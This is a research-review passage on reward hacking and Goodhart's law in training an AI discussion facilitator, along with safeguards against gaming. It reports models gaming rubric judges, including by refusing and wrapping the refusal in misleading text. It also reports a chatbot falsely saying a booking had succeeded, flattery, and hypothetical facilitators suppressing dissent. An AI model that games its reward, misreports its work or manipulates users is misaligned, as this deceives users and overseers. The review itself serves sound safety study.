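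The discussion so far has assumed that the error in the score is unrelated to quality. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop that assumption and define four outcomes that can occur as selection becomes extreme.

| Form of Goodhart's law | What happens to quality |
|---|---|
| None | It reaches its maximum, and higher scores continue to indicate higher quality |
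| Benign | It reaches its maximum, although score and quality become almost unrelated among the top scorers |
| Weak | It stays below its maximum however high the score goes |
| Strong | It falls to its minimum |

The first judge is an example of the benign form. El-Mhamdi and Hoang called their power-law case strong because score and quality become negatively correlated near the top, but it counts as weak here. The strong form in the table can occur when the judge makes its largest errors on the worst replies. For example, a judge might overrate smooth, agreeable messages, which a facilitator might write mostly when it has nothing useful to add. In the case that Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse, quality falls even faster when extreme errors are rarer, because a large error is then a stronger sign of a bad option.

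A facilitator also changes the people it talks to, which can create errors that no test on old transcripts would reveal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation system whose suggestions gradually shifted users' tastes, and a test that underestimated the shift. Across 100,000 versions of the system, test results correlated at 0.8 with users' true satisfaction. But the version that tested best had a true satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version available. They present this as a toy example, not as evidence about real systems. GUIDE's test on recorded conversations had a similar limitation, because the participants never responded to what the new facilitator would have written.

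### Four ways the link can break

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which can operate at the same time:

- Regressional: the score is only partly related to quality, so selecting on it also selects for error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing basketball players by height alone. A facilitator's highest-scoring question may have gone to an unusually talkative group.
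- Extremal: the score works over the usual range but fails outside it. One summary may help a group keep track, while a summary after every message would stop people from talking.
- Causal: the score and quality go together without the score's ingredients producing quality. Interested groups may both write more and reason better, but pressing a bored group to write more won't make it interested.
- Adversarial: someone exploits the score for their own ends. Participants who earn a bonus for six messages could split one remark into six.

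Thomas and Uminsky give a real example of the adversarial kind. When England's health service set targets for emergency waiting times in the 2000s, some hospitals kept patients in queues of ambulances or put trolleys in corridors and counted them as beds. Official figures showed 90% of patients being seen within four hours, but only 69% of surveyed patients said they had been. Another of their examples, essay-grading software, is closer to a discussion score. The software, used in at least 22 US states, relied on features such as sentence length and vocabulary, and gave good marks to computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words.

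Collecting more ratings reduces the regressional problem by averaging out random noise, but it won't correct a preference that all the raters share or show how a facilitator's more extreme behaviour would affect a group.

### What counts as reward hacking

Many later papers use the definition of reward hacking that Joar Skalse and colleagues gave in 2022. *RubricArmor* (2026) summarises it this way: reward hacking occurs when increasing an imperfect proxy reward decreases the true objective. Some researchers also use the term when the reward rises and quality stays flat. Under the strict definition, the reply that wins by luck in the 100-draft example is not a hack, because choosing by score still improved quality.

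Skalse and colleagues also proved that no useful proxy is completely safe. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains that this result holds for every environment, every true reward and all proxies except trivial ones. A trivial proxy gives every policy the same reward, so it can't mislead anyone, but a model can't learn from it either. If the proxy is the number of people who speak, for example, a developer can't rule out a policy that raises the count while making the discussion worse, though training won't necessarily find it.

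Karwowski and colleagues measured how often optimising a proxy eventually lowers the true reward. They used small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent crosses to reach a goal, and blended each true reward with a randomly chosen one to make proxies of varying accuracy. As they optimised the proxies harder, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, an effect they call "common (albeit not universal)". The figure is weak evidence of how often this would happen with a facilitator, because people choose discussion scores deliberately and a conversation is far more complicated than a grid. Agents that gave less weight to later rewards were less affected, but GUIDE's results from judging one moment at a time suggest that short-sighted rewards cause other problems.

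### The rise and fall of true reward

In 2022, Gao and colleagues published the best-known measurements of this effect in language models. Having people rate every output would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller proxy reward models on pairs of responses that the gold model had labelled. They then optimised language models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

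They described the curves using d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far a model's outputs have moved from those of the original model. For choosing the best of n drafts, the gold score is:

R = d(α − βd)

For reinforcement learning, it is:

R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how soon the proxy's errors outweigh the improvement. If α were 1 and β were 0.25 (invented values), quality would peak when choosing between about 150 drafts. Losing the whole gain would take about 24 million drafts, because the distance grows very slowly with the number of drafts. Reinforcement learning moves much further, since each update starts from where the last one ended. But at the same proxy score, the two methods had broadly similar gold scores, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher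 peak.

Larger proxy models trained on more data tracked quality better under optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to the extremal mechanism, because independent normal errors would slow the rise in quality without reversing it. Their gold model was a stand-in for people, so the experiment could not measure any gap between that model and what people want.

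Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing it in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a model directly on preferences. The study used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality.

### LLM judges and written rubrics

More recent experiments use rewards that are much more like a discussion score. They give an LLM judge a *rubric*, which is a list of written criteria such as "explains the main risk". The judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets. A developer could easily write a rubric for a facilitator, with criteria such as inviting quiet members or summarising both sides.

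In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model on a separate medical benchmark. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, averaging 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell much further, from 67.5% to about 46%. The two judges' scores would not have moved in opposite directions if the training judge had only been too generous by a constant amount.

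*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied and measured, at regular intervals, the share that a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting half of a two-part criterion or crediting a point that the response had only implied.

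A stronger judge can't make up for a gap in the rubric. Using the rubric, the three panel models rated the medical model trained with the stronger judge higher than the original model on 85.8% of prompts, but when they judged overall quality without the rubric, they rated the original higher on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a likely cause: 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, and only 8.6% went to checking correctness or penalising unwanted content. Most DQI codes also reward things a speaker includes, such as a reason or a positive remark about a group, so a discussion rubric could easily have the same imbalance.

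Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted weaknesses in a judge's scoring to find out which ones a model exploits first (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*). They added a bonus to an ordinary judge's score whenever a response used certain words, followed a certain format, included a blessing or praised itself. They tried each of these four bonuses on two sets of tasks. The models learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight cases. In the other two they never did, possibly because the rewarded behaviour was too rare for training to discover.

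Models found a bonus sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good responses. On the instruction-following tasks, they began exploiting the favoured words around step 116 and self-praise, which tended to appear in worse responses, around step 478. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is worrying for discussion scores. Researchers choose to measure features that accompany good discussions, such as giving reasons, and these may also be the first features that a model learns to produce without improving the discussion.

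High agreement with a better judge doesn't prevent this. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained judges of various sizes to imitate a gold-standard model. One of them reached an agreement score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect. But every judge that gave a score without first reasoning led to severe reward hacking, including one that had detailed rubrics. Larger judges delayed the decline and allowed a higher peak. The agreement between GUIDE's judge and human annotators is limited in the same way, because it shows how the judge handles existing replies, not those that a facilitator might learn to write for it.

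Judges that reasoned before scoring only appeared to solve the problem. The gold-standard model's scores rose along with theirs, but when the researchers read the outputs, they found that one trained model had learned to refuse requests and surround the refusals with text that misled the judges. This text still misled the gold-standard model after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against it. The strategy also worked on a public creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, where the model beat its comparison system about 90% of the time. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for adversarial strategies of this kind, but this model had only 8 billion parameters.

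All these experiments involved single responses to one user, and other language models made most of the judgements of true quality. The experiments are good evidence that rubric rewards can fail when optimised, but not that a facilitator's scores would fail at the same rate.

### When an imperfect score still helps

Almost every curve in these studies rises before it falls. A developer who optimises gently, for example by choosing among a few drafts, may get most of the benefit and little of the harm. Even after longer training, an imperfect score can be better than none. Wang and colleagues' original model scored 42.8 on a health benchmark, and training with an unmodified judge raised this to 47.4. The models trained with the bonuses for favoured words and blessings exploited them but still improved slightly, to 44.4 and 43.2. A third model, trained with a bonus for self-praise, fell to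 36.1.

With a more accurate judge, training can continue for longer before the score stops tracking quality. In the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the model trained with the weaker judge had lost a quarter of its gain on an outside benchmark by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end. But that benchmark also uses rubrics, and about three-quarters of their weight rewards the presence of particular content, so it may have missed the decline that the panel found when judging without a rubric.

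The amount of data also limits the gain from optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) finds that the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is how far the policy may move, measured by KL divergence. Once data is the limit, moving the policy further brings no more improvement. Adding data helps only slowly, since under this formula doubling the gain that 100 comparisons allow would take 100 million. Developers of facilitators are likely to reach this limit early because each rating takes up a group's time.

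Nobody seems to have traced a full curve of this kind for a facilitator. The nearest evidence comes from the legal mediator that Wei and colleagues trained. Its success rate, as scored by its judge, rose far more than the separate measure of the parties' behaviour. They reported that measure only before and after reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether behaviour never improved or improved at first and then fell back.

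## How a facilitator could raise its score without improving the discussion

A facilitator can learn to game a score without intending to cheat. Training makes any behaviour that precedes a high score more likely, even if it does nothing for the group. Each measure leaves out different things, so each can be gamed in different ways.

Suppose four neighbours are using a text chat to discuss whether to close their street to cars during the school run. Nadia wants the closure for the children's sake. Owen runs a shop and opposes it. Ruth drives her father, who can barely walk, to hospital appointments. Sam has said little. The table lists an easy way to raise each score in a group like this, and the closest evidence that a trained system would find it.

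| Score | Cheap way to raise it | Closest evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Respect and civility | Discourage anger and objections | Other chat models became more polite and cheerful; suppressing dissent is only a prediction |
| Justification | Ask people for sentences with "because" | Prediction; an early chatbot exploited a similar reward for questions |
| Agreement | Close early, or word the outcome vaguely | Early closing in simulated mediation; vague wording is only a prediction |
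| Feeling heard | Thank and flatter people | Strong evidence from other chat models |
| Equal participation | Ask quiet people for empty replies | Prediction |
| Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) | Make everyone's views alike | Prediction |
| A judge's preference | Stay silent, or write in the judge's favoured style | Silence in a facilitator; style in other language models |

### Politeness instead of dissent

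Ruth writes, "You've ignored us for three years, and now you want our road." A facilitator rewarded for respect could answer, "Let's keep this positive. What do we all love about the street?" Nadia mentions the trees, and Ruth types "fine" and gives up. Her first message might have scored 0 for respect on the DQI, and the group's average goes up because she sends no more like it. But nobody finds out what happened three years ago, which may matter for planning the closure.

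An organiser could detect this by privately asking members for their main worry before the discussion and then counting how many of those worries come up. If respect scores rise while fewer worries come up, the facilitator is probably discouraging people from raising them.

No study has shown a facilitator learning to raise its score without improving the discussion, but chatbots in an early experiment became more polite. Jaques, Shen and colleagues trained small chatbots on about 45,000 exchanges with people, using rewards such as laughter, positive emotion and asking questions (*Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, 2020). After noticing that the chatbots' language had become more polite, cheerful and supportive, the researchers began counting phrases such as "have a great day" and "you're right".

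The two best versions drew more laughter and positive emotion from new users than the original chatbot did. Yet people rated them lower overall, at 12.2 and 11.3 on a scale from 5 to 35, compared with 16.0 for the original. Jaques and colleagues suspect that repetition lowered the ratings, so the politeness may have done little harm. The experiment still shows that people can react more warmly to a system they rate lower.

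A calmer discussion isn't proof of suppression either. Friction fell in GUIDE's live test, probably because the learned facilitator was less pushy.

### Reasons on request

Suppose a participant, Owen, writes, "I'm against it." The facilitator asks, "Could you give two reasons, each starting with 'because'?" Owen replies, "Because it's bad for trade, and because people won't like it." His justification score could rise from 0 to 3, the maximum, in one message, but the other participants have learned almost nothing. A facilitator could do this with the whole group in a couple of minutes.

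When a reason matters to a group, somebody usually questions it, adds to it or changes the proposal to deal with it. If justification scores rise but these responses don't become more common, or if people stop giving reasons as soon as the facilitator stops asking, they were probably giving reasons only because they were asked to.

Nobody has tested this prediction in groups. The closest precedent comes from the same early chatbots, which could earn half a point for a question word and half for a question mark. One version, trained only to maximise reward, produced little but questions, including "where did you get??" and "how do you work for you". Current models could satisfy an equally shallow reward in fluent English, which would be harder to notice.

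### Agreement on nothing in particular

Nadia suggests closing the street in the mornings only, and Owen says he would have to think about his deliveries. The facilitator writes, "It sounds like everyone wants a safer street. Shall we agree on that and finish?" All four type "ok". The transcript shows unanimous agreement after six minutes, but only on a goal nobody could object to, and the group hasn't decided whether cars can use the street.

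Asking each member to write down privately what the group decided would reveal the problem. Nadia might describe a morning closure and Owen a plan to keep talking. The private records of the split in GUIDE's negotiation task were this kind of check.

Wei and colleagues found in simulations that models mediating legal disputes sometimes exploited the judge by closing early with superficial agreement. No experiment has shown a model learning to use vague wording to raise its score, though Tessler and colleagues expect bland statements if developers optimise for endorsement in very large groups.

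A model could go further and report an agreement that doesn't exist. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot trained on the approval of simulated users, some of whom wanted to book a ticket. The booking tool returned an error that these users couldn't see, and they tended to give bad feedback when the chatbot admitted the error. The chatbot learned to say the booking had gone through, or to talk users out of the trip with remarks such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

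Ruth and Owen can read the whole chat and object to a false summary, so a facilitator would find it harder to mislead them with one. It would be easier in a large assembly where a model reports one table's conclusions to another.

### Feeling heard without getting an answer

Ruth writes, "My father can't walk from the corner." The facilitator answers, "Thank you, Ruth, that's such a powerful point," and then asks Nadia what time the closure should start. Ruth may well report on the questionnaire that she felt heard, but no one has answered her, and the plan doesn't account for her father.

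A rule in GUIDE's playbook could work in a similar way. When someone makes a major concession for the sake of harmony, the facilitator should affirm the values behind their original choice, so that they feel heard and don't become resentful. A considerate human might do the same, but it can also raise the rating given by someone who has just lost. The rule evidently didn't raise ratings much in the live test, where the change in how heard people felt was not significant.

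To check for this, an organiser could compare each person's rating with whether another participant responded to their main point and whether the final decision addresses it. Ratings can differ from what happened even when the facilitator is untrained, as in the donation trial, where people praised an inclusiveness that the transcripts didn't show.

### What chat models learned from users' reactions

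The evidence on flattery is much stronger, because companies have trained chat models on the approval of real users. Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart to a reply, and do so about once in every thousand messages. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*) trained a reward model to predict these "love" reactions. They then used this reward, along with rewards for helpfulness and safety, to train versions of a 70-billion-parameter chat model, giving the "love" reward a different weight in each. They tested each version on at least a million live prompts.

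| Measure | No weight on love | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions | Baseline | Up 9.7% | Up 28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | Baseline | Down 4% | Down 16% |

Users often leave a heart as a conversation ends, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model therefore learned to say goodbye. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot and it replied that it had been nice chatting. With the highest weight, the model sometimes answered one unclear message after another with "Bye!" and good wishes.

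Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. That would be a serious side effect in a facilitator, which contributes mostly by asking questions.

Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in love reactions among live users. It could predict these reactions very well and still be a poor guide to what makes a good conversation. A reward model that accurately predicted how heard participants would say they felt could have the same weakness.

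OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made it so flattering that the company began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, which, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting flattery. Tests with a small number of users looked good, and the company released the model even though some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

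### When approval turns into flattery

Training on approval doesn't always make a model more flattering. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that the direction depends on whether the reward model scores agreeing replies above correcting ones. If all agreeing replies get one score and all correcting replies another, their analysis reduces to a simple formula:

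odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(β × gap)

Here β is the strength of the optimisation, and the gap is the score for accepting a claim minus the score for questioning it. Suppose Owen says the closure will bankrupt every shop on the street, and before training the facilitator would accept this half the time and question it half the time. If accepting it scores 0.4 points more and β is 5, the odds of accepting it rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and the facilitator will accept it 88% of the time. If questioning it scores 0.4 points more, the facilitator will accept it 12% of the time. A model that would have accepted the claim only 1% of the time before training will accept it just 7% of the time even when accepting scores 0.4 points more, so a facilitator that reliably questions weak claims before training has some protection.

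To test whether real reward models favour sycophantic replies, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's answer. For each question, they used the reward models to score 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the best-scoring of several replies made the chatbot more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest, which were the majority.

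Shapira and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that the bias is worse when the person who wrote a message also rates the reply. Participants who rate their own facilitator are in that position, and they are poor judges of whether someone should have questioned them.

### Flattering a few people or everyone

A facilitator might flatter only the people who reward it. In one experiment by Williams and colleagues, simulated users told a chatbot about temptations such as drug use. Most rewarded sensible advice, but some users, whose background information suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement to give in. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the chatbot learned to encourage them while advising everyone else sensibly. Standard tests for sycophancy often showed no increase, and a developer who looked only at average behaviour could miss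 the problem.

*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) found that the flattery can also spread to users who want honesty. The researchers varied how many of the simulated users in training wanted validation. Models trained with more of these users became more validating in general, even towards people who were at fault and had asked for honesty. The opening message gave only a weak clue to what a user wanted, so the model had little basis for treating people differently. It also rarely tried challenging anyone during training, so there were few chances to correct the habit through the reward.

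The researchers replaced the original reward, the simulated user's emotional state, with a language model's rating of the whole dialogue. The rating criteria never mentioned agreement, but at least three-quarters of the effect remained. The rater could still read the users' reactions, and its scores had a correlation of 0.76 with their emotional state. A judge of discussion quality would also see participants thanking the facilitator or complaining about it, so it might reward flattery even if its criteria never mentioned satisfaction.

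Both studies used simulated users in private conversations. In a group, everyone reads the same messages, so a facilitator that praised Owen's claim might lose Nadia's approval. That constraint would disappear if the facilitator could message members privately.

### Equal numbers of messages

Halfway through the discussion, Nadia, Owen and Ruth have each sent six messages, and Sam has sent two. The facilitator asks Sam, "Do you agree?" and Sam answers "yes". It then asks whether mornings would be all right ("sure"), whether Sam has anything to add ("not really") and whether Sam is happy to go on ("ok"). If the others send nothing in the meantime, all four participants have now sent six messages. Measured by message count, participation is equal, but the group still doesn't know what Sam thinks.

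The facilitator could also equalise the counts by cutting Ruth short, although she has more at stake than anyone else and may need more time. Counting words would make one-word answers less useful for raising the score, but it would reward rambling.

Reading the replies to the facilitator's invitations would show whether it was calling on people only to equalise participation. Such invitations would bring short answers that add no new information and that nobody builds on. This is a prediction, because no published study has trained a facilitator on equal participation. Calling on people can also be very useful, as it seems to have been in the city-choice trial.

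GUIDE's playbook recommends asking a quieter member to react to a specific point that an active member has made. "Sam, would Owen's deliveries still work if the street closed at 8.30?" is harder to answer with "yeah" than "Sam, any thoughts?"

### Making everyone think alike

A group whose members give identical survey answers gets a perfect DRI score, so a facilitator could raise the index by getting everyone to adopt one view. Suppose the facilitator summarises the discussion as "So safety comes first, and only a full closure makes the street safe." Owen and Ruth, tired of arguing, choose the survey answers that match the summary. Their considerations and policy rankings now fit together and match everyone else's.

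A sharp fall in the spread of a group's answers would be a warning that the facilitator may be steering people, but the group may also have converged because somebody made a convincing argument. Comparing groups would help distinguish the two. If residents of twenty different streets all end up expressing the same view in the facilitator's own phrases, the view most likely came from the facilitator.

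This is also a prediction, and perhaps a distant one, because the DRI's long surveys make it hard to use as a reward. The donation trial shows that a facilitator can shift what groups decide without being trained to. A facilitator could also score well honestly, by helping Owen and Nadia see that they accept the same facts about traffic but disagree about how much a shop's trade should count.

### Pleasing the judge

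Owen and Ruth are answering each other with "ok" and "whatever". The facilitator stays silent and records as its reason that "the group is building its own momentum." A judge that rewards restraint might accept this reason, even though the conversation has stalled.

Of the weaknesses in the table, this one has the most direct evidence from a facilitator, because GUIDE's judge often preferred silences that participants found less useful.

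A facilitator could also raise its score by recording more persuasive reasons for its decisions, without changing its behaviour. GUIDE's judge read these reasons along with each decision, although participants never saw them. Liu and colleagues instructed the judge to check each reason against the transcript and to give no credit for how well it was argued, but training with a less careful judge could reward persuasive reasons. Repeating the comparisons with the reasons hidden would show how much they had influenced the verdicts.

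Writing style is a similar risk. A facilitator could learn to use phrases its judge scores highly, such as "building on shared values", much as Wahi's system for explaining software defects did. A second judge, or a few people, could check for this by assessing the same messages rewritten in plain English.

### When participants and organisers know the score

People can also game a score themselves. GUIDE offered a $2 bonus for sending six messages of more than five words, and someone could earn it by sending versions of "I agree with what Ruth said earlier". There is little sign that people did this, since most missed the bonus, and most of those who earned it also sent shorter messages that didn't count towards it. But $2 was a small incentive for people already receiving $15, and these strangers would never meet the facilitator again.

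A participant who expects to deal with the same facilitator every month has more to gain from rating it strategically. They could give it one star whenever it asks about their evidence and five whenever it moves on. If developers train on those ratings, later versions will ask them fewer awkward questions. Williams and colleagues list such deliberate steering among the reasons user feedback can be misleading. Developers could look for unusual patterns of ratings from one person, or from several people who know one another.

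Organisers can raise a score without changing the facilitator. A council officer could choose to discuss a playground instead of parking because parking always scores lower. The officer could also invite people who already agree, fill the survey with statements nobody would dispute, or publish only the best sessions. The gain in DRI varied so much by topic in Flechtner's groups of language models that changing the topic could easily affect the score more than a better facilitator would.

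There is no published case of organisers gaming a deliberation score in this way, though English hospitals have redefined trolleys as beds to meet official targets. Recording the topic, the invitations and every session, including the failures, would make such gaming easier to spot.

### Who stays in the conversation

Suppose Ruth would rate how heard she felt at 1, and the other three neighbours would give ratings of 5, 5 and 4. The average is 3.75, but it rises to 4.67 if Ruth leaves before the questionnaire, although nobody's experience has improved. Her departure could also raise the scores for respect and agreement, and probably the DRI if her answers didn't fit the group's. A facilitator could cause her to leave without being rude, just by answering "Let's come back to that" each time she mentioned her father and never doing so.

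Selective drop-out is hard to detect because people who leave provide no further data. An organiser needs to count everyone who started, compare the initial views of those who left with the initial views of those who stayed, and try to reach the leavers with a short survey.

No study has shown a trained facilitator driving out critics. GUIDE's analysis covers only groups that completed all three tasks, so it could have missed such an effect. But drop-out probably doesn't explain its results, because participants had to finish the session to be paid and retention was, if anything, higher with the learned facilitator. Volunteers in an online forum don't have this financial reason to stay.

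Rewarding a facilitator for keeping people talking could also encourage it to flatter or mislead them. Developers of social chatbots already optimise for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a method for repeatedly improving engagement with models in live use. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), messages expressing romantic interest, from either side, predicted that the rest of the conversation would last more than twice as long. Conversations also tended to last longer after a chatbot exaggerated its abilities, claimed to be sentient or told someone their ideas had grand significance.

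These are correlations, and people who were already absorbed may have prompted such messages. But a facilitator rewarded for long discussions might learn to tell four neighbours discussing parking that their conversation could change the city. Meta's model instead learned to end conversations too soon, because it was rewarded for hearts, which people tended to give at the end. Length alone is therefore a poor sign of gaming, since different rewards can make discussions longer or shorter.

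### When a higher score is deserved

Many of the same moves also help groups, and then the score rises for the reason its designers intended. If the facilitator asks Owen for his reasons, he might say, "Because my bread arrives at 8.30 and the van can't park anywhere else." That gives the others a problem they can solve, perhaps with a permit for the van. A request to stay civil may keep Owen listening long enough to learn about Ruth's father. Even an invitation that looks empty can help if Sam was waiting for one.

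Some results from the experiments with trained chat models were reasonable. At the lower weight, Meta's model received 9.7% more hearts, while its helpfulness fell by 4%. Han and colleagues saw none of the repeated farewells that appeared at the higher weight. When Jaques and colleagues trained chatbots on one reward at a time, the reward for avoiding repetition produced the best-rated one, at 15.5. That was slightly below the original chatbot's rating but well above the 12.1 for a chatbot rewarded for its own cheerfulness. Users disliked repetition, so reducing it addressed a real fault.

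A transcript score can't distinguish a useful request for reasons from a formulaic one, because both produce a sentence with "because" in it. The difference lies in what the group does next, such as whether anyone returns to the reason given. A developer who penalised every rise in civility or justification as gaming would train the facilitator to stop asking participants for their reasons.

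## Safeguards against gaming the measure

Safeguards reduce the reward for gaming the measure, limit how much training can increase it, or detect it before release. Most of the evidence for them comes from chat models that write single replies, not from facilitators.

### Adding measures without letting one pay for another

Combining a flawed measure with others in a weighted sum may not prevent gaming, because gains on an easy measure can make up for losses on a hard one. For example, if a developer scores two facilitators on civility and on the share of members' private worries that come up in the discussion, the one that brings out fewer worries can still get the higher total by keeping the discussion more civil.

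| Facilitator | Civility | Worries raised | Average | Reward with a floor of 0.6 on worries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lets people argue | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Smooths things over | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.725 | 0 |

If the reward averages politeness with the share of participants' worries that come up, training can favour a facilitator that keeps the discussion polite but leaves half of the worries unspoken. A floor prevents this by cutting the reward to zero when fewer than 60% of worries come up, however polite the discussion.

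*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows that a reward that adds up the criteria an answer meets can make answers worse. It describes a small language model trained with such a reward on medical rubrics. The model's score on a benchmark with similar criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria for whether the answer gets the main decision right fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was not to bury the referral in text.

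The researchers could see the problem in the reward before any training by editing 300 of the original model's answers and rescoring them. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A developer could run the same simple test on a discussion score by adding an empty "thank you" to old transcripts, or deleting the only objection, and checking how the score changes.

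Grouping the same criteria, and giving credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, raised the physicians' score from 26.0 to 34.9. Rewriting the groups and adding conditions that cancel a group's credit, such as delaying urgent care, raised it to 36.8. Both results are far below the original model's 54.1, partly because the reward still added the groups together. A judge that read the whole checklist and gave one overall score did about as well (36.7), so requiring answers to meet every criterion in a group may matter less than avoiding scoring each criterion separately.

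*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses something closer to a floor for questions about images. It divides criteria into essential and additional ones, and an answer earns nothing if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. The method beat training on final answers alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points across 15 benchmarks, but it included several other changes, so the floor's contribution is unclear.

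Floors can also make learning harder, since a model learns nothing from a batch of attempts that all score zero. When the medical study merged all its criteria into one group, about two-thirds of the batches gave every attempt the same reward. A floor also works only as well as the measure it uses. For example, a facilitator could meet the floor on worries by listing everyone's worries in one message and moving on.

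### Using several judges

A developer can also score each reply with a group of reward models, called an *ensemble*, and use their average or lowest score. If one model overrates an odd phrase, the others may not. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), an early study, found that ensembles helped reduce overoptimisation. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) tested ensembles with preferences from real people and found several kinds of reward hacking that they did not prevent. Models in an ensemble can make the same mistakes, especially if they all started from the same pretrained model.

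*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found the same limit on school-level maths problems, where a program can check the answers. The reward rose more smoothly with several evaluators than with one, but after long training it kept rising while accuracy fell. Three LLM judges scoring a facilitator might all give high scores to courteous, balanced prose. Combining one judge with a private survey and a count of unanswered objections would probably protect better, because those measures are less likely to be wrong in the same way.

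### Correcting the reward with human feedback

People can also repair a reward after seeing what a model does with it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start with a reward that someone has written by hand and add a learned correction:

new reward = original reward + correction

One method corrects a flawed reward using preferences. It trains a policy on the current reward, then collects preferences between that policy's behaviour and a trusted reference policy's. It keeps the correction close to zero wherever the original reward already agrees with the preferences, and otherwise mainly lowers the reward for the behaviour that lost. The cycle then repeats. On simulated control tasks designed to provoke reward hacking, this method needed far fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch.

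A facilitator's developer could use the hand-written prompt as the reference and ask people which of two discussions went better. If they kept rejecting discussions full of empty invitations, the correction would reduce the reward for those invitations. But the preferences in the experiments came from a formula, whereas real participants may like being flattered, and a correction based on their preferences would then keep rewarding flattery. Repeating the process also has limits. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, retraining reward models on fresh feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round brings a smaller gain.

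### Limiting how far training can go

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the starting model:

training objective = reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

A larger β keeps the facilitator closer to its original behaviour, but the evidence on whether this helps is mixed. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, raised β from 0.01 to 0.1 and found that the reward fell but an outside judge preferred the replies more often. Liu and colleagues tried four values of β up to 0.1 with LLM judges that didn't reason before scoring, and found similar reward hacking with all of them. In the medical study, a β of 0.04 protected quality only because the model had barely learned anything.

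*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the success of a penalty for diverging from the starting model depends on how the reward's errors are distributed. If very large errors are rare enough (light tails), optimising under a weak penalty can still produce very high quality. If they are more common (heavy tails), some policies earn an enormous reward while being no better than the starting model.

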